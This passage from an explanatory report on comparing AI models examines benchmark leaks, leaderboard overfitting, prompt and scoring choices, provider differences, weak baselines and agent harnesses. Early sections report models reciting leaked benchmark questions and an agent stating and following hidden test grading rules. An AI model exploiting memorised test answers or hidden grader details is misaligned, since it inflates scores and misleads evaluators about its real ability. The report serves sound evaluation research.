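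The researchers then counted every answer to a leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. The others lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

The adjusted score underestimates the model's ability because it gives no credit for leaked questions the model could have solved anyway. ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval is 3.7%, but only 6 of the 164 problems could still earn points, and it solved all six. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the leaked problems and 86.5% of the rest. This gap is far smaller than the 74 points it lost in the adjustment. The true effect of the leak may be larger than the gap, since the model could also have trained on problems it did not recite.

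Agents can reveal knowledge of hidden tests while they work. Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 stated grading rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests in 23.3% of its attempts, as if the rules were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes their report and repeats part of it. In the repeat, an AI judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3 on 1.

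Some of these matches could be good guesses. When Schaeffer and Räuker asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a chorale, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but music textbooks also give conventional ranges for choral voices. Guessing poorly explains why Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it.

Researchers can also hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all filled in the hidden part much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. The new questions serve as a baseline, because a model can sometimes infer the missing part without having seen the question. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and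 Karmakar (2026) tested six older models on 513 questions and found signs of memorisation on 72.5% of them. But one of those models, DeepSeek-R1, partly reconstructed 76.6% of the questions and recalled none word for word, which is weaker evidence of memorisation than ERNIE's exact copies.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of leaks and the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests require an "edit_only" parameter that the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the detail that Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

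OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, for 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official fixes. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini wrote out details of the task's description and fix. GPT-5 had access to the official fixes and could have revealed them during questioning, so another model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model recalled. Its examples show that solutions leaked to all three models, but the effect on their scores is unknown.

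OpenAI had also judged 82 of the 500 tasks seriously faulty. If no model could pass those without knowing hidden details, the highest score without such knowledge would be about 83.6%. That would leave little room for real improvement over the best published score of 80.9%.

SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement, soon had problems too. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then judged 200 of the tasks broken in an AI-assisted review, and software engineers who reviewed the tasks judged 249 broken. Some tests are too strict and reject correct solutions, and others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. Because these faults push scores in opposite directions, a reader cannot correct a score by subtracting the share of broken tasks.

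OpenAI is not alone in its doubts about the older benchmark. The label on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now "Flawed".

### Testing again and again

A benchmark can mislead even if no question leaks, because every score gives the developer some information about the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 500 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 101 sets of random answers. They reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then take the majority answer to each question across all 101 sets. The combined answers score about 64% on this benchmark, but the same method would score 50% on new questions.

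Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this kind of attack in 2015 and proposed a defence, the Ladder. A leaderboard that uses it publishes a new score only if the score beats the submitter's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the submitter learns nothing from small random differences. Most language-model benchmarks lack this protection, since developers can download the questions and test as many versions of a model as they like.

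Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, constantly gets new questions from its users, who write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But a developer can still submit many versions of a model and publish only the one that scored highest, partly by luck. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard in the months before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the same leaderboard.

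Two identical copies of one Cohere model, submitted to measure the advantage, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the difference between the identical copies is within the margin of error, and writes that any provider may test multiple versions under a policy it published in March 2024.

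The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects that the simulation assumes an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes against the other model, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

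Even when the margins of error of two scores overlap, a developer who publishes the higher one benefits from random error. New votes after release correct this. LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

New votes cannot correct for a model that suits Arena users without being better at other work. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on Arena data and found some evidence that this can happen. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. The Arena and ArenaHard rankings have a correlation of 98.6%, but that is a comparison of existing models, so training could still raise a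 model's ArenaHard score by more than its Arena score.

### Practice on the type of question

Some models score higher because they were trained on the type of question a test uses, though not on any question from the test itself. A developer might, for instance, add many multiple-choice questions to the initial training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They do not consider it misconduct, but it makes models harder to compare.

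One study tested 56 base models. Those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and the newer models' lead disappeared. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21.

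A second experiment helps to rule out leaks. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear lead when the researchers counted the text each model gave the highest probability as its answer. The newer models had a large lead when the same questions appeared with lettered options, as in MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

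The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because a model that trains on 600,000 mathematics problems may learn mathematics as well as the format. Equal scores afterwards show that older models could catch up with a modest amount of extra training, but not that the models were equally able before.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned equal practice into a general method and applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between benchmarks by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The method raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. With equal practice, a single dimension accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Some of the smaller factors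 that researchers find in benchmark scores may therefore reflect unequal practice rather than separate abilities. However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and benchmarks agree more easily on how to rank models of such different sizes than on how to rank close competitors.

Giving models equal practice requires suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack, and the choice of data affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the practice set. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. They first apply reinforcement learning to that question. They then apply it to the benchmark's own questions without using the answers, rewarding the model when it gives its most frequent answer to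 a question.

Before this training on the test questions, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were on average 27 points ahead of their base model. Afterwards the lead almost vanished, although models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead. Training on the test questions could inflate scores, so Wang and Heckel also trained the models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, with nearly the same results. The 27-point figure is less certain because it comes from scores in the original papers, which may have used different evaluation setups. Qwen2.5-Math is also unusually easy to improve, since even random rewards raise its scores, but Wang and Heckel saw a similar pattern with Llama models.

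The method suits a buyer who plans to fine-tune a model anyway. Someone who will use the model as released needs its score without extra training, because skill with the expected format is part of what they get. Outsiders also can rarely use the method on a commercial model, because they can rarely retrain one.

Tuning all models equally before a test would change developers' incentives when they prepare for it. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, in its mathematical model, there is no Nash equilibrium among developers under current benchmarks, meaning no state in which none of them could gain by changing strategy alone. With equal tuning, and under mild conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

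### Private, dated and renewed questions

A private benchmark keeps its questions off the public web, where developers collect training data. OpenAI recommends this approach and gives GDPval as an example, because professionals write its tasks privately. But privacy also makes outside checking harder. Reviewers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they had the task descriptions, the tests and the official fixes. Reviewers of a private benchmark depend on its owner for access, and the owner may be a developer with its own models to promote.

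Private questions also become less secret with use, because testing a commercial model on its developer's servers means sending the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. A developer who owns a private benchmark can also tune its models against it. An owner can reduce these risks by letting independent auditors see the questions and by publishing old ones after replacing them.

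Dated benchmarks are easier to check. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their release dates, so anyone can select those that appeared after a model's training data ended. But fewer problems qualify with each new model. If a model solves half of 30 new problems, the standard error of its score is about 9 percentage points. Later problems may also be harder, or closely resemble old ones.

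A program can supply as many new questions as a tester wants. *BeyondBench* (2025) generates random problems for 44 algorithmic tasks and tested 101 models, most of them on 1,000 problems per variation of a task. Outsiders can generate their own set and repeat the test. Memorised answers are useless on new problems, but a developer can still train on problems from the same program. The method also works only for tasks whose answers a program can check, which leaves out much of what people use language models for.

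Benchmarks with regular new editions can cover a wider range of work, but new questions have to be written and checked each time. Their scores are also hard to compare from one edition to the next. Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's original procedure closely, yet the best model scored 10.7 points lower on their new test. If a new model scores 72% on this year's edition and the old one scored 70% on last year's, the developer has to run both on the same edition before claiming an improvement.

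## Comparing open models when prompts, scoring and serving differ

An open-weight model has no single official score. Anyone who downloads it can run a benchmark with their own prompt, scoring method and hardware, and publish the result. Its developer, rival developers, leaderboards and independent researchers may all publish scores for it, and these can be tens of points apart. Testers have fewer choices with closed models, which they can use only through servers that the developer controls. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that many closed models' interfaces don't return the probabilities that some scoring methods need.

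### The choices behind a score

A multiple-choice benchmark might include the question "Which planet has the shortest year?" with the options Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars. One prompt template lists the four options with letters and has the model answer with a letter. Another, the cloze format, gives only the question, followed by "Answer:".

Biderman and colleagues compared these templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Listing the options raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. This widened Mistral-7B's lead from 10 points to 47. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones handle lettered options better, but some choices of template still matter a lot.

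Many testers put a few solved examples before the question. This helps base models, which often can't tell what kind of answer to give from the question alone. With chat models, examples can help or hurt. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, with and without five example problems that showed only the answers. When the prompt asked for just the final answer, the examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average. Without examples, 44% of the answers were long, usually because the model worked through the problem anyway. With examples, only 4% were long. When every answer was cut short to leave no room for reasoning, the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

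The order of the answer options also matters, though it changes individual answers more than the overall score. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, ran Google's gemma4-31b on the same questions with the options in six different orders. The score stayed between 87.3% and 88.6%, but the model got only 80.3% of the questions right in all six orders.

The tester then has to extract an answer from the model's output. One way is to let the model write and have a program search the text, but the program can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. Ariel and colleagues asked a large Qwen model to put its final answers to GSM8K in a box, and it left out the box 81% of the time. A strict grader would mark all those answers wrong, so the researchers used a more lenient one for the larger models.

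The other way is to compare likelihoods. The model writes nothing. The tester looks up the probability it assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable option as its answer. Every extra token makes a text less probable, so testers often average over the tokens:

score of an option = (1/T) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens in the option. Suppose the right option has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and a wrong one has a single token with probability 0.3. Without averaging, the wrong option wins by 0.3 to 0.2. With averaging, the right option wins, because its typical probability per token is √0.2, or 0.45. Some testers divide by the number of characters instead, or correct for how common each option's text is in general.

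If the model writes its answer, the sampling settings and the token limit can also affect its score. Ariel and colleagues reran five models with random sampling instead of always taking the most likely token, and the gains they measured changed by less than a point. The token limit can have a larger effect, because it penalises models that reason at length.

Open models also differ in numerical precision. Qwen3-Coder's 480 billion parameters take up 960 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 240 gigabytes at 4 bits. The lower precision lets the model run on far less hardware, but the rounding changes its predictions slightly. The six larger models that Ariel and colleagues tested ran at 16, 8 or 4 bits, and in some cases the company running the model did not state the precision.

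### The company serving the model

Few people own the hardware to run a large open-weight model, so most testers pay a company, called a provider, to run it for them. The provider chooses the numerical precision, the serving software and often some default settings. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest through a range of providers. Willison's *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* reports that the model scored 93.3% with several providers, 80% with Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% with CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models.

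Azure scored low because it was running an old version of the serving software that ignored the setting for high reasoning effort, so the model used medium effort. Microsoft fixed this soon afterwards. A tester who used Azure before the fix would have underestimated the model by 13 points through no fault of their own. AIME has only 30 questions, so small differences between providers mean little, but a 13-point gap over repeated runs is hard to attribute to chance.

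Even one provider may not give the same answer twice at temperature zero, as Ariel and colleagues found with one company's service.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives one score per model, so readers can't use it to tell whether one provider runs a model worse than another. In Epoch AI's data on open and closed models, Kimi K2.5 appears under its own name and again as served by the provider Fireworks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also has two entries. Both entries for each model have the same index score.

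### The fragility grid

Parupudi measured how far such choices can move a ranking by giving 12 open-weight chat models 3,679 multiple-choice questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA under 26 setups, called the fragility grid. Four templates, each with six orders of the options, make 24 setups in which the model writes its answer. The other two use the cloze format and compare likelihoods. The questions and the models' parameters stayed the same throughout, and the models always chose the most likely token.

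Results vary widely between setups. Gemma4-31b scored 89% in one setup and 31% in another. On average, of the questions a model answered correctly in the standard setup, it got 85% wrong in at least one other setup. Four of the 12 models ranked first in at least one setup, including mixtral-8x7b, which ranked eleventh in the standard one.

The winners follow the templates closely:

| Template | Setups | Winner | Winning scores | Lead in questions |
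|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, "Answer with the letter only" | 6 | gemma4-31b | 87.3–88.6% | 158–206 |
| Letters in brackets, "The correct option is" | 6 | gemma4-31b | 81.5–82.5% | 187–240 |
| Digits, "Answer (1-4)" | 6 | qwen3-14b | 60.1–62.8% | 91–292 |
| Letters, "Your choice" | 6 | gemma4-31b in four, qwen3-14b in two | 74.2–75.4% | 7–27 |
| Cloze, compared by likelihood | 2 | llama3.3-70b in one, mixtral-8x7b in the other | 60.5–61.0% | 1–3 |

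The two likelihood setups are hard to defend for chat models, although Parupudi argues that all 26 setups are defensible because evaluators use each of these choices in practice. The cloze prompt never shows the options, so a question such as "Which of the following is a mammal?" has no sensible answer. Developers train chat models to reply to requests, and users read the reply, not the probability of a sentence the model didn't write. The method suits base models, for which researchers developed it. A fairer version for chat models would list the options and compare the likelihoods of their letters.

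These two setups almost certainly produced gemma4-31b's score of 31%, because it came ninth and tenth in them. Two of the four winners also came from these setups, where they led by one question and three questions. Parupudi accepts that a reader who rejects likelihood scoring for chat models would see a smaller effect. But much of the effect remains even when gemma4-31b writes its answers. Its scores then range from 89% to 52.5% or less, because it was not among the top two in one of the setups with digits, where the second-best model scored 52.5%.

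A model's knowledge of a subject is unlikely to depend on whether the options are labelled with letters or digits. Parupudi describes the first and third templates as a matched pair that differ in their labels, but their instructions differ too, since only the one with letters, of the two, includes an instruction to give just the label. The models could write at most eight tokens, and the grader marked an answer wrong if it found no label in them. An answer that began with "Looking at the options" would therefore fail even if the model could have picked the right option. For the templates with letters, the grader converted the text to capitals and looked for a separate A, B, C or D, so it could also mistake the word "a" for option A.

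The drop with digits may therefore come mostly from failures to follow the format. Parupudi leaves checking this to future work, but others could do it, because the published records include the number of setups in which the grader found no answer to a question. A careful tester who saw a strong model lose 36 points would look at a few answers and correct the prompt or the grader. But not every published score has been checked this way, and readers usually can't tell which ones have.

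The study's boldest claim is that its data don't establish the order of models next to each other in the ranking. Parupudi calls a question robust for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 setups or wrong in all 26. Only 75 of the 3,679 questions were robust for both of the top two models, gemma4-31b and llama3.3-70b. The two models differed on one of these, although gemma4-31b led by 176 questions in the standard setup. Of the 11 pairs of neighbouring models, five agreed on every question that was robust for both, four differed on one question out of 75 to 158, and two had differences that cancelled out.

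Such small samples could easily miss a real difference. One disagreement in 75 is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 7%, which is larger than gemma4-31b's 4.8-point lead across all the questions. Parupudi acknowledges the small numbers and does not claim that the models are equally capable.

A larger problem is that the selection removes the questions that could show a difference between the models. Two models can differ on a robust question only if one is right in all 26 setups and the other is wrong in all 26. A model that guessed at random among four options would be wrong in all 26 on only about one question in 1,800. The selection also excludes a question that one model gets right in 25 setups and the other in two, although that result is good evidence of a difference.

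At the bottom of the ranking, Mixtral-8x7b beat llama3.2-3b in all 26 setups, by 8.2 points in the standard one. Yet the two are tied on their 230 shared robust questions, so by this test their order, too, comes from the setup. Averaging each model's score over all the reasonable setups would be a better test, since it would keep the information in the other questions.

Two models won 24 of the 26 setups. Gemma4-31b is clearly ahead under two of the templates with letters and qwen3-14b with digits, but under the remaining templates the leaders are too close to separate. Models that are close in the standard setup also swap places easily. Gemma4-12b led qwen3-14b by three questions in the standard setup but fell behind it in 21 of the 26 setups. Comparing scores from two different templates could therefore put such models in the wrong order, or hide a large difference between others.

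### Weak baselines

Researchers who present a new model or training method usually spend weeks getting it to run well, but they may spend only an afternoon on the older model they compare it with, or copy its score from another paper. If the older model does worse than it should, the improvement looks larger than it is.

Qwen2.5's 7B base model scored 4.2% or 61.8% on MATH-500, depending on how strict the grader was about format. If a method brought the model to 65%, the gain would be about 61 points over the first score but about 3 over the second.

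Biderman and colleagues mention that the developers of the first Llama model had to copy scores for Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla from those models' reports, because outsiders couldn't run either model. Researchers can run open-weight models themselves, but to reproduce a baseline they still need to know how the original developers ran it, and reports often leave this out. For example, Biderman and colleagues infer from the published scores that the developers of the Mistral and Llama models used lettered options on ARC, but they could not find this documented in the technical reports.

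Two 2025 reanalyses examined this problem in research on mathematical reasoning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested recently published models in one standard setup and found that scores depended heavily on sampling settings, random seeds, prompt format and even hardware. Gains from reinforcement learning were modest and far below those originally claimed, while gains from supervised fine-tuning held up more consistently. Many of the original papers relied on AIME 2024, where one question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

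In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning. In most of them, the model's score before training was well below the one in Qwen's own reports or in standardised tests. In several cases, the original model, when run properly, scored higher than the trained model.

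*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven. If its baseline was too low, a better prompt alone would have produced some of the 21.4 points that random rewards appeared to add. The comparison between correct and random rewards is more reliable, because both gains are measured from the same baseline and an error in it cancels out.

A carefully run baseline can still mislead. Ariel and colleagues studied chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. Researchers measure its benefit by comparing it with direct answering, but in 16 of the 20 published comparisons the team examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the direct answer too. The team therefore used a requested baseline, in which the prompt asked for only the final answer, and a forced baseline, in which the researchers also wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after 16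 more tokens.

The choice of baseline can change which of two models appears to gain more from chain-of-thought. Suppose models A and B both score 20% when forced to answer immediately. When they are merely asked for only the answer, A still scores 20%, but B reasons anyway and scores 50%. With chain-of-thought, A scores 50% and B scores 60%. B therefore gains more than A when measured from the forced answers (40 points versus 30), but less when measured from the requested ones (10 points versus 30).

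This happened for 20% of model pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. The reversals are in which model gains more from reasoning, not which scores higher. Changing the prompt template had less effect, since two random templates ordered 92% to 96% of pairs the same way. The most accurate model in the study, the commercial Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought on MATH-500 when compared with its requested answers and 16.0 points when compared with its forced answers.

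The choice of baseline also changed general conclusions. Larger models are often said to gain more from chain-of-thought. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight model families with the requested baseline, but in only four with the forced baseline.

Ariel and colleagues don't consider either baseline correct for every purpose. Someone who will ask a model for short answers should measure gains against such answers. But that baseline depends on a single sentence in the prompt. Rewording the request reversed 13% of pairs on GSM8K, compared with 1% under the forced baseline. The forced baseline has its own weakness, because some models answer differently when someone else starts the reply. The team suggests reporting how often a model's direct answers were long. If w is that share, then

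gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max, w was 0.79, and the formula gives 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The formula worked less well on GSM8K and failed on HotpotQA, where long answers are often just long names.

### Choosing a setup on principle

A common standard would remove many of these differences. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI proposed one called OLMES. For English multiple-choice benchmarks, it fixes the template, the solved examples and the correction for answer length. It tests each model with lettered options and in the cloze format, and counts the better result. On the ARC-Challenge scores above, this rule would give Mistral-7B 72.4% and Falcon-7B 40.2%, a lead of 32 points instead of 10 or 47.

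The rule is useful because the same setup isn't always equally fair to two models. A small base model may know the answer but be unable to match it to the right letter, while the cloze format puts a chat model at a disadvantage. If each model gets the format that suits it, the comparison comes closer to measuring what they know. A buyer whose product needs lettered answers would still want the scores for that format.

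Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) object in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that OLMES picks its settings by convention and by highest accuracy, neither of which shows that a setup distinguishes models well. They looked for better criteria in a setting where developers often choose training data for a large model by training small models on several candidate datasets and keeping the dataset whose model scores best.

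The evaluation setup can determine how models rank. Researchers compared six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data, using two setups with different prompt templates, metrics and ways of combining tasks. The order of 12 of the 15 model pairs differed between the setups, and the dataset that ranked first in one ranked last in the other.

Qian and colleagues judged each setup by three criteria. Scores should rise as a model trains on more data. The ranking of the models should stay much the same from one checkpoint to the next. And the best model should stand clearly above chance, which they measure as

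(best final score − score from random guessing) / typical variation between late checkpoints

They applied these criteria to eight choices, using 26 models with 2 billion parameters each and 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They tested each choice by comparing pairs of setups that differed only in that choice. Prompts with five solved examples did better than prompts with none in 70% of comparisons, and using several prompts was better than using one. The cloze format did better in 76% of its comparisons and lettered options in 20%, because models this small have barely learned to answer with letters.

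The largest difference was between metrics. Accuracy won only 6% of its comparisons, while the probability the model assigns to the right answer won 93%. If that probability rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 35%, the model still ranks the wrong answer higher, so accuracy doesn't change even though the model has improved.

The advantages shrank with three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy won 37% of its comparisons and lettered options won 38%. The best setup therefore depends on the model's size, so a developer who keeps the same setup from the first small experiments to the finished model will use a poor one at some stage. Three models are too few to show at what size the developer should switch.

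The criteria reward a clear and steady signal, but such a signal may not be valid. Qian and colleagues note that a setup could meet all three criteria while measuring only a narrow ability. The study covers base models during training, so it gives no reason to use the cloze format for finished chat models, which face different problems, such as answers in the wrong form.

The practical remedy for finished models is to have one tester run them all and publish the details. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the prompt templates and answer-extraction rules used for the firm's index. Readers may disagree with these choices, but the firm applies them to every model in the ranking.

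### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag closed ones by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a progress index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

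Other estimates of the gap range from three to ten months. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its Capabilities Index since January 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) compares the open model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives 4 to 7 months for two slightly older open models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

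The estimates disagree partly because they measure the lag on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, though no score had changed. An estimate made on the day of an open release will therefore be lower than one made a month later. The dates also affect which models are compared. Barry's estimate came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro did, so it can't be compared directly with Raschka's.

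How far open models appear to lag depends on the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Leaked questions or closer tuning to the public benchmarks could explain the difference, but the private benchmarks may also test different or harder abilities, on which open models really are further behind.

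Combining benchmarks can hide such differences. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) fits a trend line to the gap on Artificial Analysis's overall index, and the line reaches zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average gap over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of three months on a different index from the same firm.

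A small error in an open model's score can also cause a large error in its estimated lag behind closed models, because new closed models are released at intervals. In Epoch AI's data, the open model Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has 151.6 points, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, has 153.5, and GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, has 150.0. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points less, this method would have put it more than eight months behind. A provider that runs an open model badly could easily lower the model's score by two points.

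These estimates all compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the gap between what open and closed developers can build is longer.

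## Comparing AI agents that run in different software

A harness affects every turn an agent takes during a task, so two testers who run the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses can get very different scores.

### What a harness does at each step

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a code repository. Before each turn, the harness assembles the model's input: general instructions, the bug report, a list of tools and some record of the earlier steps. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file or run the tests. The harness parses the request, runs the tool and adds the output or an error message to the record. When the record gets too long, the harness drops the oldest parts or replaces them with a summary. It also sets how many turns the model gets, whether to retry a failed command, and whether anything checks the work before the agent submits it.

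Between turns, the model keeps only what the harness shows it again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions an agent needs compared with people. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh on every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

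An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, so a single score can't show how much each contributed.

### How far scores move

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects reported cases of a model's score changing with the harness, the software that runs it as an agent. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard harness for comparing models, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. The 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point range among the six leading models in SEAL. The figures come from Morph, which sells tools for coding agents.

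The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that tests models in several harnesses, found larger gaps on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent, a harness built for coding, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. Few people would choose a general-purpose harness for coding if they had a specialised one, so most buyers would face smaller gaps.

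The most systematic evidence comes from Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*. They ran ten models in seven harnesses on the same 274 tasks, which include business, research and software work. A program checks the files the agent leaves behind and gives partial credit for each completed part. These are the average scores for six of the models:

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
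|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 66.3 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| Codex | 69.8 | 66.8 | 68.6 | 64.8 | 65.1 | 62.4 |
| OpenCode | 71.0 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 65.1 |
| OpenClaw | 73.1 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 69.0 | 67.3 | 58.3 |
| Hermes | 71.2 | 68.4 | 66.3 | 67.4 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| Goose | 71.5 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 67.0 | 25.9 |
| Nanobot | 66.5 | 64.2 | 61.8 | 67.2 | 65.2 | 34.3 |

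The gap between the best and worst harness is 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. No harness is best for every model, and a developer's own harness isn't always the best for its models. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in five of the other six.

Qwen's collapse in Goose is partly due to its attempts to use tools that Goose doesn't have. Goose has no tool for reading text files, so a model has to read them through the command line, as other models did. In the 261 Qwen runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, the model tried 69 times to use a tool that didn't exist, nearly always one for reading files. But these attempts occurred on only 33 tasks, so they can't explain the whole gap. In some other runs, Qwen reached the right decisions but kept reconsidering the details without writing the plan that the task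 required.

The share of tasks an agent completes in full can depend on the harness even when average scores are similar. GLM-5.3 averaged 70.3 in OpenCode and 68.6 in Codex, but it fully completed 35.8% of the tasks in OpenCode and only 22.3% in Codex.

### Model, harness and interaction

With scores for several models in several harnesses, researchers can divide the differences into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

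The model effect is how far a model's average score is above or below the overall average, and the harness effect is the same for a harness. The interaction is what remains of a pair's score after subtracting the overall average and both effects. It is positive when a model and a harness do better together than expected from their separate averages.

Four cells of the table are enough to work through an example:

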